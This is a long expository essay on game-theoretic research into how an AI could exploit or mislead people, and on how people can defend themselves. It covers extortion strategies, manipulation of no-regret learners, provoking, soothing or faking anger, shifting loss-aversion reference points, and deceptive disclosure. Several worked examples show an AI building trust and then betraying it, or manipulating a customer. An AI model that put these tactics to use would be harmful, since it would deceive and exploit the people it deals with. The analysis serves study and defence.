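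Both extortioners earned more than the students they played but less than the generous programs, which let students outearn them. The strong and mild extortioners averaged 19.2 and 20.8 euro cents a round, while the mildly and strongly generous programs averaged 23.5 and 23.7. The reported earnings imply that a point was worth ten cents, so the strong extortioner would have earned about 37 cents a round against a fully cooperative student.

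Students cooperated in 34% of rounds against extortioners and 68% against generous programs. The gap widened as the games went on. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing a generous program. Against the strong extortioner, cooperating 10 percentage points less often cost a student 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents.

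Hilbe and colleagues doubt that the students lacked time to discover that cooperating would raise their payoffs, because the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar rewards for cooperating. The theoretical payoffs support this reasoning. Moving from constant defection to constant cooperation raises a player's average payoff by 0.91 against the strong extortioner and by 0.77 against the strongly generous program. More than half of the participants said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

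Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) reached a different conclusion with the same two strong programs in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*. They divided 256 students at Zhejiang University into eight groups of 32. The students in each group played against either the extortioner or the generous program, for about 60 or about 500 rounds, and either knew or did not know that their opponent was a computer.

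The extortioner outscored the generous program only in the long games in which students knew they were playing a computer. It averaged 2.94 points a round there, and the generous program averaged 2.26. In half of its matches, the extortioner averaged more than the 3 points that constant mutual cooperation would have earned. The students' cooperation with it rose from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred. When students didn't know they were playing a computer, the generous program scored higher in both the short and the long games, as it had in Germany. In the long ones, cooperation with the extortioner declined over time. In short games in which students did know, the two programs scored about the same.

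Time to learn therefore matters, but it isn't enough. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine than from a person. But the students who knew they were playing a computer also knew that it ran a *fixed* program, so they may have given in because punishing it was pointless, even if they resented it. The experiment changed both beliefs at once, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would treat a human with a fixed strategy the same way. Which explanation is right matters for an AI that people know is a machine but believe can change its strategy. If people gave in because resistance was futile, they should resist such an AI more than they resisted the Zhejiang program.

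Extortion by people depends on their position too. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that participants tried to extort each other but succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, their attempts just destroyed cooperation. In one treatment of *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, the more powerful player in a group had no special insight into their partners but could have one replaced, a threat the partners could not match. Thirteen of the 29 powerful players turned to extortion, and they earned 27.1 cents a round, compared with 22.1 for the other powerful players. Their partners earned 16.1 cents, about 6 cents less than they would have earned with a powerful player who didn't extort.

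### Planning against a learner who has no regrets

Computer scientists often define a learner by its results. A *no-regret* learner earns, over a long match, at least nearly as much per round as the best fixed action would have, whatever the opponent does. Many simple algorithms achieve this by nearly always playing the action that would have earned the most so far. Mark Braverman and colleagues called such algorithms *mean-based* in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2018).

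Regret is calculated with the opponent's moves held fixed, so it leaves out any influence the learner has over them. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection earns more than cooperation against either move, so a no-regret learner ends up defecting nearly all the time. Press and Dyson's extortioner can get only 1 per round from such a learner. But the learner also gets only 1 against tit-for-tat, where steady cooperation would have earned it 3. Press and Dyson's evolutionary player avoids this loss because it judges a whole way of playing by its long-run score. Two reasonable models of learning therefore lead to opposite predictions about whether a learner gives in to extortion.

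No-regret learners are vulnerable in other games. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved that a planner facing one can always get nearly the Stackelberg value or more, under a mild condition on the learner's payoffs. The planner repeats the best commitment, altered slightly so that the learner has a single best reply. Any other reply gives the learner a lower expected payoff, so the share of rounds in which a no-regret learner chooses one shrinks toward zero. The planner doesn't have to announce the commitment, because the learner works it out from experience.

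In the checking game, for example, a person who uses a no-regret learning rule comes to trust an AI that chooses at random each round and works properly just over two thirds of the time. The AI's average payoff is then almost its Stackelberg value of 7/3, even without a binding commitment.

A more devious AI might build up trust and then betray it. Suppose it works properly for 600 rounds. A mean-based person trusts it, having earned 600 points more by trusting than they would have by checking. The AI then starts cutting corners. Each shortcut reduces that lead by 2 points, so the person keeps trusting for another 300 rounds. Over the 900 rounds the AI averages (600 × 2 + 300 × 3)/900, which is again 7/3, the Stackelberg value. Deng and colleagues prove that when the learner has only two actions, no plan can earn more than this value in the long run. The same is true in zero-sum games, where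 the Stackelberg value equals the value of the game and the planner gains nothing.

With a third action, the planner can do better. This game is adapted from the one Deng and colleagues use. The person's payoff is listed first.

| | AI chooses top | AI chooses bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Person chooses left | 0.01, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Person chooses middle | −1, −2 | 1, −2 |
| Person chooses right | 0, −2 | 0, 2 |

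The AI would like to play bottom while the person plays right. But if it commits to bottom more than half the time, the person's best reply is middle, and the AI loses 2. If it commits to bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 whatever the person does. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

Suppose instead that the AI plays top for 500 rounds and then bottom for 500, against a mean-based person. The person settles on left during the first half, after which left would have earned 5 points in total, right 0 and middle −500. When the AI switches to bottom, left loses its lead within a few rounds and the person moves to right. Middle now earns 1 point a round more than right, but its total starts from −500 and only catches up at the very end. The AI collects 2 points in nearly every round of the second half, so it averages almost 1 point a round over the match.

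The AI gains by spending the first half giving the middle option a bad record. The person ends up with almost no regret, since none of the three actions would have earned a noticeable profit if played throughout. Deng and colleagues note that the total payoffs for each action are enough to predict a mean-based learner's next move, so the planner can treat those totals as a state it can control. Finding the best way to do this is a hard planning problem, and they left open how to solve it in general.

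Braverman and colleagues had already found a similar effect in selling. A seller facing a mean-based buyer can take nearly all the value the buyer gets from the goods, whereas a seller who makes one ordinary offer usually has to leave the buyer some of it. They also showed that other no-regret buyers can limit the seller to the best revenue from a single sale.

### How a learner can limit the loss

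A person in the three-action game could have avoided the loss by asking a more specific question. Instead of comparing actions over the whole match, they could have looked back only at the rounds in which they chose right. In those rounds, middle would have earned about 500 points more. This comparison is *swap regret*. If the learner plays *bₜ* and the planner *aₜ* in round *t*, and *u* is the learner's payoff, then swap regret is

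max over π of Σ [*u*(π(*bₜ*), *aₜ*) − *u*(*bₜ*, *aₜ*)],

where π is any rule for replacing each action with another. A *no-swap-regret* learner keeps the average of this quantity close to zero in the long run. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour published a method in 2005 for turning any no-regret algorithm into one with this property.

Deng and colleagues give a short proof that such a learner caps the planner's gain. Over all the rounds in which the learner played some action *b*, the planner used some mixture of actions α. If *b* were clearly not a best response to α, the learner would have earned more by replacing it with a better action in those rounds, and so would have swap regret. So *b* is at least nearly a best response to α, and the planner's average over those rounds is no higher than a planner could get by openly committing to α. The same argument applies to every other action the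 learner played, so the planner's average over the whole match cannot stay above the Stackelberg value.

The proof also shows why a learner with only two actions is safe. Swapping one action for the other then means playing the other throughout, which ordinary regret already covers.

*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that, conversely, if a learning algorithm does not keep swap regret low, there is a game in which a planner earns substantially more than the Stackelberg value against it. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) shows that against an algorithm that does keep swap regret low, the planner does best in the long run by playing the same Stackelberg strategy in every round. Theorists call such algorithms *non-manipulable* because the planner gains nothing by leading the learner through a sequence of phases.

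Even with this protection, the planner's advantage can take a very long time to fade, according to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026). The protection also requires stronger conditions when players have private information or the game has several stages, and most dealings between people and an AI have both features.

Non-manipulable learners can still do badly. If an AI always goes straight in Chicken, a person with no swap regret learns to swerve, and both get the same payoffs as if the AI had visibly committed first. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) notes that when both players use no-swap-regret algorithms, either can get their own Stackelberg value by dropping their algorithm while the other keeps learning, so a player may have good reason to be the first to stop learning.

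It is unclear which kind of learner people most resemble. If they respond mainly to how often an opponent has played each move, as Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors data suggest, they play much like mean-based learners, and a planner could manipulate them in games with three or more actions. But the opponents in that study had no long-term plan, so the experiments discussed below, which used adversaries trained to steer human choices, are a more direct test.

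### When the planner faces many learners

An AI that runs a marketplace deals with many people or programs at once. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) give the example of sellers who use pricing algorithms on a platform whose owner knows far more than any of them. They show that the owner can manipulate the sellers as a group even when each seller has no swap regret.

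In Collina and colleagues' example, two learners each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point for matching the planner's choice. The planner earns a point when the learners disagree. If the planner alternates between 0 and 1, neither number builds up a lead, so both learners keep choosing almost at random and disagree about half the time. If the planner chooses at random instead, even with a fair coin, one number gets ahead by chance, and both learners then lean towards it and agree more often. A pattern that changes over time therefore beats every fixed strategy, which is impossible against a single no-swap-regret learner. The proven advantage is only about 0.00001 points a round, so the example shows that a planner can manipulate a group, but not that it can gain much by doing so.

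Facing more learners can leave the planner worse off. Against a single no-regret learner, the planner can guarantee itself the Stackelberg value, but *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game with two such learners in which the planner earns less.

Collina and colleagues also construct algorithms that protect the whole group. The target is the set of outcomes that could arise if the planner used fixed strategies and the learners played a Nash equilibrium among themselves in response. In every round, the learners measure how far the history of play has drifted from this set. They then solve an imaginary game in which they keep their real payoffs but the planner earns more by increasing the drift, and they play their parts of its equilibrium. The average distance from the target after *T* rounds is at most √(2/*T*), or 0.01 after 20,000 rounds. (Collina and colleagues report that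 ChatGPT 5.6 produced an initial version of this algorithm containing the key insights.)

The learners need to know one another's payoffs and agree on a common procedure, but they don't need to know what the planner wants or share random numbers. In an extended version, each learner can detect when another has abandoned the procedure and then switch to protecting themselves.

Computation is another obstacle, because finding a Nash equilibrium in every round can be extremely slow in large games. Collina and colleagues prove that no general shortcut exists unless equilibria are easier to compute than computer scientists believe. Their proof uses a planner who earns exactly what a learner could gain by changing action. To stop this planner from profiting, the learners have to find an approximate equilibrium of whatever game they are in. Ordinary users of an AI system would need an organisation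 or software acting for all of them to defend themselves this way.

### Can a simple imitator hold its own?

Copying the action of whichever player earned more in the last round is a much simpler defence, and it works surprisingly well in some games. *Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) describes an earlier experiment by the same three researchers and a colleague, in which people played against learning programs in a *Cournot duopoly*, a game where two firms each decide how much to produce. People easily beat all the programs except the one that used this rule.

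They then asked how far ahead of this imitator an opponent could get with unlimited patience and perfect knowledge of what the imitator will do. Suppose the person imitates in Chicken and starts by swerving. An AI that goes straight gets 4 to the person's 2, but the person then copies it and goes straight in every later round. The AI can tie those rounds by going straight or lose them by swerving, so it can never add to its two-point lead. If the AI cares only about its own payoff, it does best to swerve in every round, which gives both players 3 each time.

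Duersch and colleagues call imitation *essentially unbeatable* in a game if an opponent's total lead can never exceed the largest lead possible in a single round. Imitation is essentially unbeatable in every symmetric game where each player has two actions. *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2013) extends this result to larger games where each action *a* can be assigned a number *f*(*a*) so that a player who chooses *a* against *b* finishes the round ahead by *f*(*a*) − *f*(*b*). Many standard models in economics have this structure, including Cournot duopoly with linear demand, contributions to a public good and the use of a shared resource.

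The proof for tit-for-tat takes one line. If the opponent plays *a*₀, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ and the imitator starts with *b*, the imitator's later actions are *a*₀, *a*₁ and so on. The opponent's total lead is

[*f*(*a*₀) − *f*(*b*)] + [*f*(*a*₁) − *f*(*a*₀)] + … + [*f*(*a*ₙ) − *f*(*a*ₙ₋₁)] = *f*(*a*ₙ) − *f*(*b*).

Everything in between cancels, so the total lead is no more than the lead from one round. For tit-for-tat, Duersch and colleagues prove that this structure is both necessary and sufficient for this limit to hold.

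In some games, copying an opponent only when they did better is safer than tit-for-tat, which always copies their last action. The same paper describes a three-action game in which an opponent can lead a tit-for-tat player through a cycle of actions and gain 8 points on them every three rounds. A player who copies only successful actions eventually reaches the third action and never leaves it, so the cycle stops.

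Both rules fail in rock-paper-scissors. If the imitator plays rock, the opponent plays paper. The imitator then copies paper, the opponent plays scissors, and so on, with the opponent winning every round. Duersch and colleagues prove that, in a finite symmetric game, an opponent can build an unlimited lead over someone who copies successful actions only if there is some set of actions in which each one earns less than another in the set when played against it.

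A player using the copycat strategy of Feldman, Kalai and Tennenholtz (2010) nearly matches the opponent's average payoff in any symmetric two-player game. But Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2012), in *Once Beaten, Never Again*, point out that copycat is far more sophisticated than simple imitation, since the player must solve a new zero-sum game in every round. The copycat guarantee also assumes that the opponent cannot perfectly predict the player's next action.

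All these results assume a symmetric game, in which both players have the same actions and payoffs. A person who checks an AI's work has different actions from the AI, so they cannot copy its decision to cut corners. Imitation is a more realistic defence for a small firm whose competitor uses an AI to set prices, because the firm can see and match the competitor's prices.

More importantly, an unbeatable imitator doesn't necessarily do well, because "unbeatable" only compares the two players' payoffs. The prisoner's dilemma shows how poorly an unbeaten player can score. The table gives long-run average payoffs against the extortioner with χ = 3. The students' own average is calculated from the extortioner's score and the relation it enforces between the two players' payoffs.

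| Opponent of the extortioner | Opponent's average | Extortioner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1.91 | 3.73 |
| Students in Wang and colleagues' long games who knew about the computer | 1.65 | 2.94 |
| Plays tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |
| No-regret learner | 1 | 1 |

Tit-for-tat forces the two players' average scores to be equal, and the extortioner's rule allows equality only when both average 1. A person who plays tit-for-tat therefore gets about half as much as one who gives in completely. Accepting the lower score is worthwhile if the extortioner eventually relents, or if the two are competing for something that only the higher scorer can have. Otherwise, the person does better by giving in, even though the extortioner then scores more.

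## Do anger and other emotions make people easier to exploit?

The students who refused to cooperate with an extortioner gave up money to keep a greedy opponent from getting more. An AI that foresees this kind of anger has to offer a better deal, unless it can calm the person down in another way that requires giving up less. Economists have mostly studied this with a game of only one offer and one reply.

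### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing.

Nash equilibrium allows almost any split. If the responder's strategy is to reject anything below 40%, the proposer's best response is to offer 40%, and the responder then has no reason to change strategy. But a responder who cares only about money would not carry out this threat, because a small offer is better than nothing. Theorists exclude such threats with *subgame perfect equilibrium*, which requires each player's strategy to be a best response at every point the game could reach. If the proposer can divide the money as finely as they like, the only outcome left is that the proposer offers nothing and the responder accepts.

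Real players behave very differently. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), collected 875 offers from earlier experiments. Of these, 71% were between 40% and 50% of the money, and fewer than 4% were below 20%. Responders often rejected low offers. High stakes made little difference. When Indonesian participants played for the equivalent of three months' income, only 5% of offers were below 20%.

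These figures do not hold everywhere. Lesorogol, Marlowe and colleagues (2009) found that behaviour varied markedly across 15 societies, from American undergraduates to Amazonian, Arctic and African hunter-gatherers. An AI that expected everyone to behave like an American student would therefore misjudge many people.

### What a readiness to reject is worth

Fehr and Schmidt explain these results with *inequality aversion*. If a player receives *x*ᵢ and the other receives *x*ⱼ, the player's utility is

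*U*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − α max(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ, 0) − β max(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ, 0).

Here α measures how much the player dislikes being behind, and β how much they dislike being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α and is less than 1.

Suppose the proposer offers a share *s* below one half. Accepting leaves the responder behind by 1 − 2*s*, so it is worth *s* − α(1 − 2*s*). Rejecting is worth 0. The responder therefore accepts if

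*s* ≥ α/(1 + 2α).

With α = 1, the smallest acceptable offer is one third. However large α is, the responder never holds out for more than half.

Suppose an AI makes the offers for an owner who cares only about money. If it knows a person's α, it offers the smallest share that person will accept. Someone with α = 1 gets a third of the money, while someone with α = 0 gets nothing. If the AI knows only how α varies in the population, it has to make everyone the same offer. The table uses the rough distribution of α that Fehr and Schmidt chose to match the experiments.

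| Share of people | α | Smallest acceptable offer | Person gets if AI knows only the distribution | Person gets if AI knows their α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 30% | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 10% | 4 | 4/9 | 0 | 4/9 |

When the AI knows only the distribution of α, an offer of 1/4 earns it an average of 0.45, because 60% of people accept. An offer of 1/3 earns 0.60, and an offer of 4/9 earns 0.56. So it offers everyone 1/3, and the most demanding 10% refuse. If it knows each person's α, its average rises from 0.60 to 0.78, while people's average falls from 0.30 to 0.22.

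Most of this loss falls on easy-going people, who did well before because the AI couldn't distinguish them from people who would have refused a lower offer. The most demanding people get more money than before, but they are no better off by their own standards, because an offer at their threshold is worth the same to them as a rejection. Anger raises the minimum offer a person will accept, but an AI that knows everyone's α offers exactly that minimum, which leaves every responder with a utility of zero.

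The person also has to recognise a greedy offer. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt discuss, everyone knew how much money was at stake. If an AI's owner and a customer are splitting $100 but the customer thinks the total is $60, a customer with α = 1 will accept $20 instead of holding out for $33.

Finally, anger protects people only if their rejection stops the deal. In a 1997 experiment by Werner Güth and colleagues, one proposer made an offer to several responders, and the deal went ahead if any of them accepted. By the fifth and last round, 71% of responders were willing to accept nothing, and the average offer had fallen to 15%. In an experiment in four countries, nine proposers instead competed for one responder, who was getting practically everything after five or six rounds. Anger therefore does little to protect a customer from an AI that can easily find other customers, and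 customers who can choose between competing AIs have little need for that protection.

### When payoffs depend on beliefs

Inequality aversion depends only on who gets what. Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences*, argue that the usual experiments can't separate it from revenge, because players can reduce inequality only when they also have a clear reason to retaliate. Aina, Battigalli and Gamba (2020), in *Frustration and anger in the Ultimatum Game*, review other findings that a theory based only on outcomes can't explain. For example, people reject more offers when they had expected better ones, and fewer when they have to wait before replying.

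In 1989, John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced *psychological games*, in which payoffs can depend on what the players believe as well as on what they do. In equilibrium, each player chooses a best response and all these beliefs are true.

Matthew Rabin used this idea to define *fairness equilibrium* in 1993. His players want to help those who mean well and hurt those who mean harm. To calculate a player's total payoff, Rabin takes the kindness they think the other player is showing them, multiplies it by one plus the kindness they show in return, and adds the result to their money payoff. The most hostile action has a kindness score of −1.

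This can make a crash in Chicken an equilibrium. Suppose the payoffs are half those in the earlier table, and each player expects the other to go straight even though it means a crash. Each sees the other's choice as hostile, with a kindness of −1. Going straight in return also has a kindness of −1, so it is worth 0.5 + (−1)(1 − 1) = 0.5. Swerving has a kindness of 0, so it is worth 1 + (−1)(1 + 0) = 0. Both players therefore go straight, although either would get more money by swerving. If the payoffs were more than twice as large, both would prefer to swerve because money would outweigh resentment.

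Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith (2019), in *Frustration, Aggression, and Anger in Leader-Follower Games*, model anger as a response to disappointment. A player's frustration is the payoff they originally expected minus the best they can still expect, or zero if that is negative. Suppose an AI can offer an even split, which gives each side 2, or a greedy one, which gives its owner 3 and the person 1. The person can reject only the greedy offer, and then both sides get 0. Accepting the greedy offer is worth

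1 − 3θ × frustration,

where θ measures how prone the person is to anger. Rejecting is worth 0.

A person who was sure of an even split feels a frustration of 1 when the AI makes a greedy offer, and rejects it if θ is above 1/3. But if they were sure the offer would be greedy, they feel no frustration and accept it, however hot-tempered they are. So with the same hot-tempered person, the game has one equilibrium in which the AI makes a fair offer and another in which it makes a greedy offer and the person accepts. In a third, the AI randomizes between the two offers and the person rejects a third of the greedy ones. Battigalli and colleagues find that, in equilibrium, an anger-prone second mover in games like this never earns less money than a calm one.

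The AI would prefer the equilibrium in which people expect greed, and it may be able to bring it about. Suppose θ = 1, and the person expects a greedy offer with probability *p* and plans to accept it. Their frustration at a greedy offer is then 1 − *p*, so they accept it as planned if *p* is at least 2/3. Battigalli and colleagues mention Turing Pharmaceuticals, which faced accusations of price gouging in 2015 after it raised the price of a drug from $12 to $750 a dose. In their model, customers who had always expected to pay $750 would not have been angry.

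An AI can also escape anger by avoiding blame. In one version of the model, people blame others for their intentions. The threat of anger then no longer secures a fair offer in equilibrium, because the person remains convinced that the AI meant to be fair and treats a greedy offer as a slip. Battigalli and colleagues themselves question the assumption that people never revise such beliefs. In another version, angry people don't care whom they hurt. If the person can accept the greedy offer and take more than 3 from a bystander, they always prefer this to rejecting the offer, so the AI keeps its 3 and the bystander bears the loss.

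Aina and colleagues tested the model with a similar game played by 350 students, according to Bocconi University's *Anger can hurt us and others*. Some responders saw a greedy offer before replying, while others decided in advance how they would respond to one. Those who faced the offer rejected it more often, and among them, those who had expected a fair split were more likely to reject. The researchers also tried to raise expectations by increasing the responder's payoff from the fair option, but this had no significant effect. The evidence that disappointed expectations cause rejections, rather than merely accompany them, is therefore mixed.

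### Anger as a commitment

The economist Robert Frank argued in the late 1980s that emotions can solve commitment problems. Once someone has cheated you, taking revenge rarely benefits you. But if others know that you will lose your temper and take revenge anyway, they have a reason not to cheat you, just as a driver in Chicken has a reason to swerve after seeing the other driver lock the steering wheel.

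This only works if other people can recognise the emotion. Aina and colleagues describe an experiment by van Leeuwen and co-authors in which face-reading software detected anger in responders who rejected low offers. Observers also did better than chance at picking out the responders who would later reject low offers, using photographs taken before the responders knew anything about the game.

People with a real temper benefit from facing a skilled predictor. In the table above, people with α = 4 got nothing from an AI that couldn't identify them, but 4/9 from one that could. Pretending to have a temper would not help against an AI that can identify people accurately, just as bluffing fails against an accurate forecaster in Chicken.

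The main objection to Frank's argument is that an opponent who can predict an emotion may also be able to change it. The studies that Aina and colleagues review include several ways of doing this:

- **Provoking anger.** In zero-sum games where an angry player does worse, Uri Gneezy and Alex Imas found that people seemed to foresee this and deliberately angered their opponents.
- **Soothing it.** Making responders wait before they reply increases the acceptance of low offers. Responders also reject fewer greedy offers if they can send the proposer a message expressing their anger. An AI's owner might find a complaint form cheaper than a fairer offer.
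- **Faking it.** Proposers are more generous to responders who express anger. An AI could send angry messages whether or not it would ever reject an offer, and a person reading text has no face to check.

Anger is therefore most reliable as a commitment when the opponent cannot influence it between the offer and the reply, but an AI that talks to someone throughout a negotiation has many chances to do so.

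Emotions with unrelated causes don't even deter greedy offers, because they don't depend on the offer. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) cites experiments in which sadness and disgust made people reject more unfair offers. Engelmann, Meyer and colleagues (2019) studied fear in *The neural circuitry of affect-induced distortions of trust*. Each of 41 participants decided how much of 24 Swiss francs to send to a stranger, who received triple the amount and could return any amount. During some decisions, the participants faced the threat of a painful electric shock unrelated to their choice. The threat reduced the average transfer to a stranger by 1.1 francs, and reduced investments by 0.9 francs when a computer determined the return using the same odds.

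Fear made these participants hand over less money, which made them harder for a dishonest partner to exploit. But it also made them miss gains from an honest partner, and a rival who wanted a deal to fail could take advantage of that.

An AI may already have some of the knowledge it needs to use emotions in this way. *Sparks of Rationality* steered language models towards sadness or disgust, and most of them then rejected unfair offers more often, as people do. The paper suggests that this may be because the models' training data describe the effect. But predicting how a particular person will feel is much harder than knowing the general pattern.

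### Losses and reference points

People also react more strongly to losses than to equal gains. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's *prospect theory* represents this by measuring outcomes from a reference point *r*. In its later form, an outcome *o* has the value

(*o* − *r*)^0.88 if it is a gain, and −2.25(*r* − *o*)^0.88 if it is a loss,

using their typical estimates. The theory also gives small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little.

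Someone who can move the reference point can change a person's choice without changing the payoffs. Suppose a person can take $40 for certain or flip a coin for $100 or nothing. For simplicity, count each dollar lost as 2.25 dollars gained and ignore the theory's other features. If the person starts from zero, the coin flip is worth 50, so they choose it. If they already think of the $40 as theirs, the coin flip is a chance to gain $60 or lose $40, which is worth 30 − 45, or −15. They keep the $40 and give up $10 on average. An AI that has to pay the person therefore gains by telling them that the $40 is already in their account.

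*Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) used simulations to test whether preferences based on prospect theory put people at a disadvantage. The "AI" was a simple learning program that maximised its expected payoff. The "humans" were programs with prospect-theory preferences, so the results include no data on real people.

The simulated humans who learned from experience had no clear disadvantage overall. They did better than the AI in versions of Chicken where the players couldn't remember earlier rounds, under two of the three ways of setting the reference point. They did worse in a coordination game like the choice between two cafés, where they never earned more than an opponent of a different kind.

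The most successful player in that coordination game was a simulated human who knew the payoffs and never adapted. It got its preferred outcome against every learner, but when two such players met, each insisted on its own favourite and both got nothing. It succeeded through stubbornness, a form of commitment, so its success is little evidence of how loss aversion affects play. No player in these simulations tried to shift another's reference point, which is the more obvious way to exploit loss aversion.

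### Do people feel the same way about machines?

Anger can only protect people from an AI if they get angry at what it does. Aina and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Sally Blount in which responders rejected fewer offers when an algorithm split the money at random than when a person chose the split. Alan Sanfey and co-authors reported in 2003 that people also rejected unfair offers from a computer less often than the same offers from human partners. The Zhejiang students cooperated more with an extortioner when they knew it was a computer, which fits this pattern, although they also knew that its strategy was fixed. If people find it hard to blame a machine, an AI's owner may keep more of the money by letting it make a greedy offer than by making the offer in person.

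People can also be less generous towards machines, even when they expect them to cooperate. Jurgis Karpus and co-authors ran nine experiments, published in 2021, in which participants played cooperation games with a person or an AI. Participants expected the AI to be as cooperative as a person, but they returned its cooperation less often and exploited it more. Taking advantage of a machine may trouble people less.

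*The effects of social presence on cooperative trust with algorithms* (Liefooghe, Min and Aarts, 2023) also found a difference in trust. All 101 participants played against the same program, but some thought it was a person. Those participants trusted their opponent in 43% of the rounds in which they had the choice, compared with 23% for participants who knew it was an algorithm. But the first group had also met their supposed opponent on a video call, which may account for part of the gap. Another group met the same woman by video but knew they were playing an algorithm, and they trusted it 30% of the time, not significantly different from either of the other groups. The points also had no cash value.

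None of these machines could hold a conversation, and a fluent language model might seem more like a person with intentions. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) covers a related case, in which people judge responses to an ultimatum offer that a language model makes on someone else's behalf. If the responder rejects the offer, the person who delegated the task loses the money, so an angry responder can still punish a human if they remember that the AI is working for one. These judgements show what people consider appropriate, but someone who approves of rejecting a greedy offer may still accept it when the money is real.

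## Can an informed AI mislead someone who knows it may be trying to?

An AI often knows things people don't, so it can change what they do by giving them information as well as by working on their feelings. Someone who knows what the AI wants could ignore everything it says, but would then miss anything true and useful. Game theorists study this problem with a *sender*, who has or can produce information, and a *receiver*, who has to act. How far the sender can mislead the receiver depends on what the sender can fake and on whether the receiver knows how the sender decides what to say.

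### When the sender can say anything

*Cheap talk* is communication that nobody can check and that doesn't itself affect anyone's payoff. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and in effect reports only which range contains the truth.

Suppose an AI knows how much a person should spend on repairing their house, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The AI works for the builder and would like the person to spend 10 more than that. Each side wants to minimize the squared distance between the amount spent and its own ideal. If the person believed any exact figure the AI gave, the AI would add 10 to the true one. A person who expected this would subtract 10, the AI would then add more, and soon the person could learn nothing from exact figures.

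The AI can still credibly say "small job" when the right amount is below 30 and "big job" when it is above 30. The person spends 15 after the first message and 65 after the second. When the right amount is exactly 30, the AI would like the person to spend 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it has no preference between the two messages. It prefers 15 when the right amount is lower than 30 and 65 when it is higher, so it has no reason to lie.

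With these vague messages, the person's average squared error is 308, compared with 833 if they ignored the AI. But the person's wariness also hurts the AI. The outcome's average squared distance from the AI's ideal is 408, whereas it would be only 100 if the AI could commit to telling the exact truth.

If the AI wants the person to spend *b* more than they should, the dividing line is at 50 − 2*b*. Once *b* reaches 25, the AI can't send any useful message. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, notes that every cheap talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which messages carry no information. This is the only kind of equilibrium in zero-sum games and in games where the sender always wants the same action. So an AI that wants a sale whatever the facts can't persuade a fully rational buyer with words alone.

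### When the sender can hide facts but not invent them

In models that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published in 1981, the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose an AI sells used cars, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to a buyer. It has a certified test result for every car and can show it or withhold it. A buyer would offer the average value of the cars without results for any one of them, so the AI gains by showing the result for every car worth more than that average. This lowers the average for the rest, which gives the AI a reason to show more results, until only the worst cars are left. A buyer who treats a missing result as bad news therefore learns what every car is worth.

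The argument fails if the buyer doesn't know whether the AI has a result to show. If the AI has results for only half the cars, in equilibrium it hides every result below about 41.4. The buyer offers 41.4 when the AI shows no result. That is the average value of those cars, so the buyer still pays a fair price on average, despite knowing less than before.

A fully cursed buyer sees no connection between the AI's silence and what it knows, so they offer 50 for a car with no reported result. The AI then hides every result below 50. The cars it keeps quiet about are worth 41.7 on average, so the buyer overpays by about 8.3. The AI has misled this buyer without saying anything false. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, distinguishes lying, which depends on a message's accepted meaning, from deception, which depends on how the audience interprets it.

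### When the sender designs the evidence

A sender can also decide in advance what evidence to produce. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), the receiver sees both how the sender designed the evidence and the result. The paper's example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who wants the correct verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if she thinks the chance of guilt is at least 50%.

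Without evidence she acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead her to convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can do better with one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows this, so a report of guilt raises her estimate to exactly 50%, and she convicts. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she does what the prosecutor prefers when she is indifferent.)

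The judge now convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Out of every 100 defendants, she is right about the 30 who are guilty and the 40 she acquits. That makes her right 70% of the time, the same as with no evidence.

To find the best investigation in general, Kamenica and Gentzkow start from Bayes' rule, which requires the receiver's beliefs after the evidence to average to her belief before it. In the prosecutor's example, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. They show that this is the only restriction, since every distribution of beliefs with this average can result from some investigation. Let *v*(μ) be the sender's payoff when the receiver believes the chance of guilt is μ, and let *V* be the lowest concave curve that never falls below *v*. The most the sender can get is *V* at the receiver's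 starting belief. For the prosecutor, *v* is 0 below one half and 1 from there on, so *V*(μ) = 2μ up to one half, and *V*(0.3) = 0.6.

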